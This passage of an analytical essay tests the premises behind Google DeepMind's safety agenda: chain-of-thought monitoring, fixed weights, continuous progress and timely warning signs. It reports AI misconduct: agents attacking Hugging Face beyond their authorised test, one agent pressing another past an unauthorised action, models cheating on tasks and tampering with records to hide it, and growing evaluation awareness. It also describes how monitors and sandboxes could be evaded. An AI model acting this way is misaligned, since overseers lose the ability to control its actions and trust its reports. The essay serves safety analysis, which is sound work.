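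The boundary is not very clear, since Genewein and colleagues also discuss internal world models among the evolutions. More importantly, most of the shifts they describe would leave Google DeepMind's 2025 premise intact. A system with analogue hardware or an explicit world model would probably still learn from data and use a lot of computation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn how the physical world works, but the premise could hold even if he is right.

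Shah and colleagues draw on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat specialised ones. He called this the "bitter lesson" of 70 years of AI research. The lesson supports learning and search, but not language models in particular. If a more general method replaced language models, that would be another example of the lesson. Albanie sees the transformer as one such example, since it succeeded the convolutional network, a design with more built-in assumptions about its data.

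The premise is fairly safe, but only because it rules out little beyond brain emulation and systems that barely learn. As Filan noted, this also means it justifies fewer research choices. Amplified oversight may still work after even quite large changes. Filan asked about an AI that reasons with explicit probabilities instead of today's methods, and suggested that human oversight could still provide such a system with information about which outcomes people want. Albanie agreed that this was plausible, but thought Google DeepMind would have to revisit some components heavily.

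Other safety measures depend on much more specific assumptions about AI. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if people can read that reasoning. Tests before release are informative only if the model does not change too much afterwards. Guarding a model's weights keeps a capability from people who would misuse it only while few models have it. The paradigm could continue for decades even if all of these assumptions stopped being true.

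### Readable chains of thought

Many models now write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read the chain and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which such a monitor was much better at catching models that cheated on their tasks than a monitor given only the models' actions.

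*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Its co-authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sutskever endorsed it. In a transformer, information moves up through a stack of layers, and a result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. If a task needs a long enough series of steps, some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought. People can usually understand this text because the model learned language from human writing. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to, but that tendency is less reliable.

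Even then, a monitor may miss dangerous behavior. A model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only correct answers, a model's reasoning may drift from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write what they like to see, and this can happen even when they reward only the final answer. New architectures might let a model reason internally. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeats the warning and proposes a check that is easy to run, in which an ordinary language model grades whether a chain of thought is legible and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer.

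OpenAI has since taken a step towards internal reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of Astra is a "looped" transformer. The output of a group of layers goes back into the same layers several times before the model writes anything, so some of the reasoning never becomes text. Looping is attractive because it is efficient, and Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. By Google DeepMind's definition, this efficiency gain makes the loop a normal algorithmic improvement within the current paradigm.

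Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, responded that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and his colleagues said OpenAI had limited the loops so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

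OpenAI's own tests are a more direct measure. The company reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The looped design may not be the cause of the decline in monitorability, since Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research, and that it also needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on reading the chain of thought.

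The decrease shows why developers should not treat readable reasoning as a fixed feature of the paradigm. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability regularly, publish the results for each model and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. A developer that adopts an architecture without readable reasoning could document that decision when it deploys the model.

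### Weights that stay fixed after training

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. This helps with safety because the model people use is the one the developer tested. A safety case built on those tests would be much weaker if the model kept changing after release.

Researchers are trying to remove this limitation through continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience without losing old ones. Genewein and colleagues include it among the missing ingredients that researchers are "frantically working" to add, and they expect an AGI-level system to have it. They class it as an evolution of the current paradigm. If they are right, progress within the paradigm may end its reliance on fixed weights.

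Shah and colleagues already allow for some training after release, to correct a model's behaviour in situations the developer did not anticipate. The developer would control those updates and could test each one. A model that learned from every customer's work would be much harder to keep up with, because thousands of copies might develop in different directions.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Models can already keep notes and retrieve stored documents, which some researchers count as continual learning in a broad sense. Shah and colleagues recognise that a model that learned enough from its context could drastically change its abilities and tendencies, perhaps undoing its safety training. This is part of the problem of goal drift, which Google DeepMind defers.

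Shah and colleagues deferred it partly because of a limit of current architectures. Transformers are designed to train quickly on many chips at once, which greatly reduces their capacity for step-by-step reasoning. Shah and colleagues therefore thought that reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift might require a significant architectural innovation. Looped transformers relax that limit somewhat by adding steps of reasoning inside the model. This reason for waiting is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, though that does not mean Astra's goals will drift.

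### Capability in a few large models

Google DeepMind's defences against misuse work best when only a few models have dangerous abilities and a developer guards each one. High training costs have helped keep that number small. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Far fewer models pass higher thresholds, so a handful of companies may stay ahead even as many others reach the level the leaders had a few years earlier.

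Running the models is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The trend toward spending more on running models works in the other direction. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if developers improve performance mainly this way, open-weight models, which anyone can download, become somewhat less important, because someone who had such a model, or had stolen a private one, would still need a lot of computing power to get the best out of it. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, although other organizations hold most of the computing power used for AI.

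Genewein and colleagues also think superintelligence could plausibly emerge from many AI agents working together, perhaps without anyone designing the group as a whole. A developer might then have no single model to guard.

One measure in Google DeepMind's plan would still help once an ability has spread. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure. A developer whose model is the first to find such flaws can start this work before other models can find them too.

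## Testing the premise that progress is approximately continuous

Even if AI keeps improving through learning and search, a model far more capable than the last could catch its developers off guard. Google DeepMind assumes that there will be no large jumps of this kind. Shah and colleagues state the premise that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, though not necessarily with calendar time.

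The premise lets the company use current trends to decide what to prepare for. If the trend points to the next models being better at attacking computer systems, the company can improve its misuse detection before they arrive. It can also strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs models, before any model can copy its own weights out of one. If progress were less predictable, the company would need wider safety margins. If any capability could appear at any time, no developer would have the resources for adequate protection.

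Shah and colleagues do not need perfect predictability. They can accept sudden improvements as long as these are:

- Not too large. A model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. The harms that concern Google DeepMind mostly require someone to carry out a complex plan, and a model that only sometimes succeeds would probably fail somewhere along the way.
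- Not too frequent. Surprises are rare enough that the developer can deal with each one at reasonable expense. A company can mount an emergency effort now and then, but it can't run on them.
- Not too general. The improvement affects a narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses still get in the way of real tasks.

Shah and colleagues give something like a threshold only for the first of these, treating a rise from chance to above 90% as the kind of jump to worry about. They do not say how many surprises a year would be too many, or how many abilities must improve at once before a surprise counts as general. When the evidence is mixed, a defender of the premise therefore has a lot of room to argue that it still holds.

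### How smooth progress can become a rush

A limit on how far AI capabilities can jump for a given increase in inputs slows progress in calendar time only if those inputs grow slowly. Research effort, one of the inputs, may grow quickly because AI systems can supply more and more of it. Shah and colleagues use a simple model from growth economics to illustrate what could follow.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work the software gets from a given amount of computing power. In the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to effort^λ / *A*^β, where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as *A* rises.

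Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then do twice as much research, so effort is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for effort gives

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(λ − β + 1)

The growth rate (*dA/dt* divided by *A*) is therefore proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

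If β = 1, λ = 1.2 and the first doubling lasts 12 months, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The change is easy to miss at first, because the second doubling still takes more than ten months. But after ten doublings, the doubling time is three months. The first ten doublings take almost six years, and the next ten take less than a year and a half.

In this example, efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, in the sixth year just as in the first. Efficiency therefore grows smoothly relative to effort, even though it shoots upwards when plotted against time.

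*r* may not be above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues, as summarised by Shah and colleagues, estimate *r* = 0.83. With β = 1, each doubling would then take about 1.12 times as long as the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time would have grown from 12 months to 39. But the standard error is 0.15, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. In other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

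The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes its projected progress too fast, and keeps the stock of computers fixed, which makes it too slow. It can't be used to predict whether a rush will happen, but it shows that one could happen even if progress is continuous.

In his interview with Albanie, Filan described how a developer might keep up. Its current safety measures would be good enough until research effort had doubled, and by the time effort had grown by a factor of 1.3, the developer would have found new measures that would still be good enough beyond that doubling. Albanie agreed with this description. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, effort initially takes a little under five months to grow by a factor of 1.3, but after ten doublings it takes about five weeks. At that pace, the plan has to rely on automated safety research.

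### Google DeepMind's evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues begin with the history of other technologies. In 2021, Grace and colleagues published a search for cases of extremely rapid progress on things people were trying to improve. They found several cases in which progress on at least one measure jumped by more than a century's worth at the previous rate. But the researchers had looked hard for these jumps, so Grace concluded that the chance of one in AI is fairly low.

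The division of AI research into many smaller problems also makes large jumps less likely. If progress requires solving all of them, the unsolved problems limit how much a breakthrough on one can help. If the solutions can replace one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, so an unusually large one makes less difference. Researchers also tend to solve the easiest problems first, so later breakthroughs are harder to find.

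This argument is weaker for a new training technique that affects everything at once. Shah and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that such a technique will appear within the current paradigm and perform far better than its predecessor from the start.

Studies of language models provide more direct evidence, because researchers can vary the computation and see how well they can predict the results:

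- Owen found that scores on two broad collections of tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points when he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computation.
- Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less computation than the model itself needed.
- Ruan and colleagues showed that three underlying factors explain most of the variation in eight standard test scores across many families of models. The most important factor, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation.

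These results support the premise, but how reassuring they are depends on which one a planner uses. Training computation has grown fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. With an error of 20 points over that period, a planner could expect a model to pass 50% of a set of dangerous tasks and find that it passes 70%. The error of one point is much more reassuring, but it applies to an average, which can hide large surprises on individual tasks.

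The studies also mostly varied the scale of training and kept everything around the model the same. In practice, developers also improve models after the main training run and build better scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Shah and colleagues warn that capability might look less smooth if researchers included these changes.

### The dispute over emergence

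Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew larger. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a smooth trend in overall capability will not help a developer prepare for them.

Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to near-perfect performance in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. In both cases, training computation had grown by roughly a factor of ten or more since the previous model. When two measurements are that far apart, even smooth progress can look like a sudden jump.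 Ruan and colleagues revisited some of Wei's examples and predicted them accurately with their own method.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most apparent cases of emergence come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it scores only 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 95% it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A measure that gives credit for partly correct answers makes the same progress look gradual.

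Shah and colleagues argue that the evidence most favorable to their premise does not show that emergence is an illusion or that the premise is safe. We usually care about the all-or-nothing measure. An attacker trying to break into a server, for example, gains nothing from a program that is 95% right. It isn't clear that anyone can predict success on such a task from a smoother measure. Researchers may also identify the right smooth measure only after the ability has appeared, which is too late for a warning.

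Developers can partly fix this by running a model thousands of times on the same task, which can detect a success rate of one in a thousand long before the model becomes reliable. They would then see gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump, but only on tasks they thought to test and that the model can already do occasionally. So the dispute leaves the premise reasonably well supported for general capability, but much less so for any particular dangerous ability.

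### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The studies above mostly concern models that developers replaced long ago. Newer results let us test the premise on systems much closer to the ones that worry Google DeepMind.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Models that did not reason step by step before answering had improved at six points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about eight points a year to about 15.

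Epoch AI fitted the straight line to data collected on 1 September 2026, and the fit implied with 90% confidence that a new leading model released on 3 September would score between 162 and 171. GPT-6 Astra was released that day and scored 167 by Epoch AI's measurement, within the predicted range. Average progress since GPT-5 has therefore been about 16 points a year, close to the trend.

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 fits the premise less well. On the trend for non-reasoning models, a new leading model in mid-December 2024 should have scored between 129 and 139. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored about 143, roughly eight points above the trend, or about 16 months of progress at the old rate. Because the index covers many kinds of tests, this unexpected gain was general.

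Even so, it was the only surprise in three and a half years of data, and 16 months is far smaller than the century-sized jumps that Grace and colleagues found. A safety team could probably have coped with it. A model several years ahead of the trend would be harder to cope with, and nothing in the index suggests that 16 months is the maximum.

Scores rose more dramatically on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to succeed in them. People can solve all of the environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the common software that connects each model to the test. A planner who saw only the 0.5% score in March would have had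 little reason to expect this rise, because a score near zero gives almost no indication of how close a model is to succeeding.

This does not clearly break the limit on size. Opus 5 was an intermediate step, so no model went from failure to reliable success in one release, and 62.7% is not reliable. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, which the foundation obtained with a different harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers. The model was the same, so better software around it was enough to raise the score from 62.7%.

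Shah and colleagues had worried about this kind of improvement. When a developer finds a better way to use its own model, it can test the combination before releasing it. But if outsiders find one that works through ordinary paid access, users may suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows how large such an improvement can be, but it isn't an example of this danger, because OpenAI itself designed the features that produced it.

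The jump was also fairly narrow. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index of intelligence, but only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports an increase from 65.7% to 72.6%. These gains are solid but much smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3.

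However, we should not count on future surprises staying narrow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that scores on different tests are well correlated, even across domains. Part of the reason may be that newer models are better at most things, so the correlation is weak evidence about any single release, but it suggests that abilities usually improve together.

Of the three cases, cybersecurity is the hardest to reconcile with the premise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

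AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even the faster of the two trends predicted. The institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

Part of the difficulty was that the test had few tasks left that the models could not complete. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. AISI had set this limit low to keep results comparable over time, so its figures understate what the models can do. The estimated task lengths for the newest models are therefore very uncertain at the upper end. But the trend does not depend on any single earlier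 model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend is also close to the pace METR measured on software tasks.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. It was stronger than the version AISI had tested earlier, so a model can improve noticeably without a new release, and a developer that tested only an early version would underestimate the finished one.

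None of these results shows a leap from total failure to reliable success, but the surprises seem worryingly frequent. AISI had to revise its trend within three months, and two models then exceeded the new one. By September, OpenAI was calling Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". A developer that had based its defences on the November 2025 estimate would have fallen behind repeatedly within a year.

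The surprises were narrow, since the release that included GPT-5.5 and its stronger Pro version was close to the trend on Epoch AI's index, even though GPT-5.5 was far above AISI's trend for cyber tasks. But Shah and colleagues tolerate narrow surprises because they expect a model's other weaknesses to prevent serious harm. That expectation is less convincing for cyber attacks, which need fewer other abilities than, say, building a weapon in a laboratory. In AISI's simulated networks, the models can already chain many steps together, and being unable to do so is the sort of weakness that was supposed to hold them back. However, these networks have no active defenders and give the model a foothold at the start, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

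### Why outsiders cannot fully check the premise

These measurements all track capability over time or compare one model with the next, but the premise, as Google DeepMind words it, is about capability relative to inputs. To test it, we would need to know how much computation, data and research effort went into each model. Developers do not publish these figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a jump in inputs or a jump in the capability OpenAI got from them.

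The same problem affects the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, and found a break in the index and some of the others around the time reasoning models arrived. The premise held if the faster progress came from developers' extra spending on reinforcement learning and inference, but this was a moderate break in continuity if reasoning let developers get much more out of the same resources. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which happened.

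Research effort is even harder to measure than computation because there is no agreed method. A company could count its researchers, their hours or their experiments, and would also have to decide how to count work done by AI. When a model does surprisingly well, a defender of the premise can always say that more effort went into it than outsiders realised. Any surprise can be explained this way, so a premise that relies on this defence is not much use for planning.

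Developers could fix part of this without revealing very sensitive information. They could report the ratio of the computation each model used to that of its predecessor, and publish forecasts of its test scores before training finishes. They could also test models at more points during training. Shah and colleagues find that jumps are rarest when measurements are close together, and the improved version of Mythos Preview shows how much can change between two measurements.

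In the meantime, measuring capability against calendar time is an imperfect but useful substitute for measuring it against inputs, because a safety team has limited time to react whatever went into the model. The team can prepare if capability stays close to its trend over time, but a sudden jump leaves it less time to react, even if inputs jumped too.

### OpenAI's "continuous world" and its critics

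OpenAI bases its case for iterative deployment on its belief in a "continuous world". In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI adds that AI models have become steadily more useful, which has given the world time to experience each improvement and adapt.

OpenAI's claim is vaguer than Google DeepMind's because OpenAI never says what progress is continuous relative to. It could mean that progress is continuous relative to inputs, over calendar time, or from one release to the next. The argument for learning from each release works only if the differences between releases are modest and there is enough time between them to learn something.

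The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The essay points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend one would have extrapolated from the past, so continuous progress can be extremely fast. OpenAI also expects the future to differ from today more than today differs from the 1500s, and the essay objects that predicting such an upheaval does not make it safe.

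The best reply is that the two predictions are compatible. As the growth model shows, progress can be smooth relative to inputs and very fast in calendar time. OpenAI also wrote only that this transformation would start within a few years, whereas the essay takes it to mean that centuries of change would happen in that time. Predictability does help developers prepare, but only if they have enough time, and the criticism is right about that. Google DeepMind plans for very fast progress, but OpenAI's statement doesn't address what happens if releases come too fast to learn from.

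OpenAI had said that it held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected a sudden AGI moment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about that release, replied that none of the caution rested on this belief. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, much as it claims to do now (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

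Brundage has the stronger case on the history, since Altman later credited the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. On the burden of proof, OpenAI can point to another passage in the same statement, which says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. That is a good principle, and it contradicts the attitude Brundage feared. But OpenAI does not specify in the statement how much evidence would be enough to delay a release, so his worry remains reasonable.

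Nolan also quotes Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would meet this condition. On general capability, the evidence since then supports OpenAI. Epoch AI's index had 11 new high scores between the release of o1 in December 2024 and June 2026, and none beat the previous best by more than about three points, which is less than three months of progress. Astra then beat June's best score by about 4.5 points. The steps have been much larger on cyber tasks.

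Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that AI will not go from useless to self-improving overnight, but he worries about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks several have already happened, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. He expects the most important ones to come later, when safety methods may fail just as models become capable enough for that failure to be disastrous. Removing the last human from a process could be one such point, because an AI system that still needs a person at one step is much less useful than one that needs nobody.

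Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps, but note that large jumps are rare in other technologies even though thresholds are common. Their example of a threshold is step-by-step reasoning, which only begins to help once a model is large enough, but average performance with this method still improves smoothly with scale. Epoch AI's index partly supports Mowshowitz on o1, but suggests that the break was moderate.

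That answer concerns capability, but Mowshowitz is also talking about safeguards. A safeguard is all-or-nothing, like the test that only counts perfect answers. A sandbox works until a model finds a way out, and a monitor catches deception until a model learns to fool it. A model can improve by the same small amount each month, pass every test for 11 months and escape its sandbox in the twelfth. Even if Google DeepMind's premise holds, the company would still need to know in advance roughly how capable a model must be to defeat each safeguard.

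## Testing the premise that warning signs arrive in time

Developers can learn that a safeguard is about to stop working only from a warning sign, such as a test result or an agent behaving strangely during training. Google DeepMind's agenda depends on such signs most openly, because it defers work on some risks. Shah and colleagues point out that waiting may show a worry to be unfounded or suggest a remedy nobody would have thought of earlier. They also admit that a plan covering all future developments would be stronger. Theirs leaves out, for example, AI scientists inventing technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

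OpenAI's iterative deployment depends on warning signs from systems it has already released. The company wants to start work on a safeguard when harmful effects "begin to surface", for example when a model deceives its operator. That is much better than waiting for an accident, but OpenAI still has to notice those first effects.

### The doubt about a fire alarm

Doubt about this premise goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where students are filling in a form. A student alone in the room reacts 75% of the time. Students in groups react much less often, because each sees the others staying calm and doesn't want to look foolish.

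A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels silly for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no equivalent, because no single event will make it socially safe to say that the time to prepare has come. He does not expect experts to provide the alarm either, because they often think a major technology is decades away when it is only a few years away. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for another fifty years.

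Forecasters have also predicted AI too early, since it has seemed about ten years away for decades. So a few forecasts that were too slow don't show that the next one will be too slow. The argument about embarrassment is stronger because it applies even to people who have good evidence.

Yudkowsky was writing about society's general willingness to prepare for AGI, and a developer's safety plan needs less than that. A company can decide in advance that a particular measurement will stop an experiment, so the person on duty doesn't have to risk looking foolish by calling for a stop. His objection is therefore most serious for a plan that relies on people to recognise danger when they see it.

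### What makes a sign timely

A warning sign is timely only if it meets four conditions:

1. The sign appears before the harm.
2. Some instrument, such as a capability test or a monitor, can detect it.
3. Someone sees it and understands it soon enough.
4. The developer acts on it.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An odourless gas leak fails the second, and a smoke detector beeping in an empty house fails the third. The fourth depends on whether a company is willing to stop or change course, and it may not be, even with perfect instruments.

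The conditions also have to fit into the time available. Let *W* be the time between the first detectable sign and the harm, *D* the time people take to notice and understand the sign, and *R* the time they need to put a safeguard in place. The warning is early enough only if

*W* > *D* + *R*

Faster progress shortens *W* but doesn't automatically shorten the other two. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This horizon used to double about every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. Suppose a model shows a weak form of a dangerous ability two doublings before it can do serious harm. The developer would have had 14 months of warning at the old rate and would have eight at the recent one. If AI research accelerated until the horizon doubled every month, the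 developer would have two months.

### How the deferral of goal drift has aged

Google DeepMind's decision to set goal drift aside is a good test of the premise, because the paper gives specific reasons for it. Researchers call the cause of such drift an ontological crisis, a change in a model's picture of the world that unsettles its goals. For example, someone who has devoted her life to protecting people's souls and then stops believing in souls has to decide what her goal now means, and her friends might not be able to predict her answer.

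Shah and colleagues argued that models were still far from this, citing a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who expected AI to lag well behind people for a long time at meta-learning, the skill of learning how to learn. Picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt is one form of meta-learning. They also cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests this skill and was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

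AI systems have since become very good at these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation has recorded a score of about 98% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025, the month after Google DeepMind published its paper, to 92.5% in July 2026. The benchmark therefore stopped supporting the deferral within about 15 months of the paper's publication.

The scores show that models can now work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, at least when the rule concerns small coloured grids. The puzzles don't test whether a model can rebuild its understanding of the world, because each one is self-contained and the model doesn't have to retain what it learns after answering. Developers also know what the puzzles look like, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar ones.

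ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the skill that matters here, because the system has to learn from what happens as it explores. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score only with OpenAI's features for managing what it remembers. A model would need memory to keep learning throughout a long task, so this result is more relevant to concerns about goal drift than the scores on the coloured grids.

While models scored low on ARC-AGI, Google DeepMind had decent evidence that goal drift was far off. High scores are poor evidence that it is near, but they remove that reason to wait, so Google DeepMind now needs another reason or a test that measures goal drift more directly. Such a test could compare what a model tries to achieve before and after weeks of continuous work.

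Shah and colleagues wrote that it is important to keep monitoring meta-learning so that they notice when goal drift becomes more plausible, but they did not specify a score or event that would end the deferral. The team may well think differently about goal drift by now. Still, in July 2026 Shah and Farquhar recommended reading the 2025 paper, which contains the deferral and its original reasons. One of those reasons relies on a test that AI systems have nearly mastered.

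One sign related to goal drift came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the attack. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. One agent paused over an action it had recognised as unauthorised. Another then told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline.

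These agents changed what they were pursuing because of messages they read while running, and nothing suggests that they had revised their picture of the world, as they would in an ontological crisis. The change could be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves as if it had a different goal in an unfamiliar situation, and Google DeepMind's plan covers that. But Shah and colleagues also worried, more generally, that what a model learns from its context might override its safety training. A test of grid puzzles would not have revealed this kind of change.

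### Whether the instruments can still detect danger

A developer that knows which warning signs to look for still needs tests that can detect them. METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of how much AI systems can do on their own. In 2026 the best models exceeded the range it can reliably measure, and METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As with AISI's cyber tests, when a model completes nearly every task, its score doesn't show whether it is slightly or far more capable than the test requires.

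Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A developer that had planned to tighten its security once a model reached 40 hours could not tell from this result whether the model was some way short of that threshold or well past it.

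Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI and found that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

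The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the earlier model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and concludes that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that prediction, and the newer model might just mention its suspicions more often. But if models can recognise a test without saying so, the visible signs understate evaluation awareness, and a developer that saw fewer signs could not be sure that awareness had fallen.

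Evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to trust, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Dangerous behavior in a test still reveals a real problem, whether or not the model knew it was being tested. But a developer that defers a risk is relying mostly on good results.

The summer's incidents provide some evidence that the instruments can detect warning signs. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes models that tried to hide their cheating, including by tampering with records of their actions, but wrote very openly about these attempts in their chains of thought. OpenAI also used chain-of-thought monitors to review the training of the main model behind the attack, and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both increased over the course of a training run.

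OpenAI had improved its monitors after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so that success doesn't show that they would have raised the alarm beforehand. The success also depended on readable reasoning, which developers may not keep.

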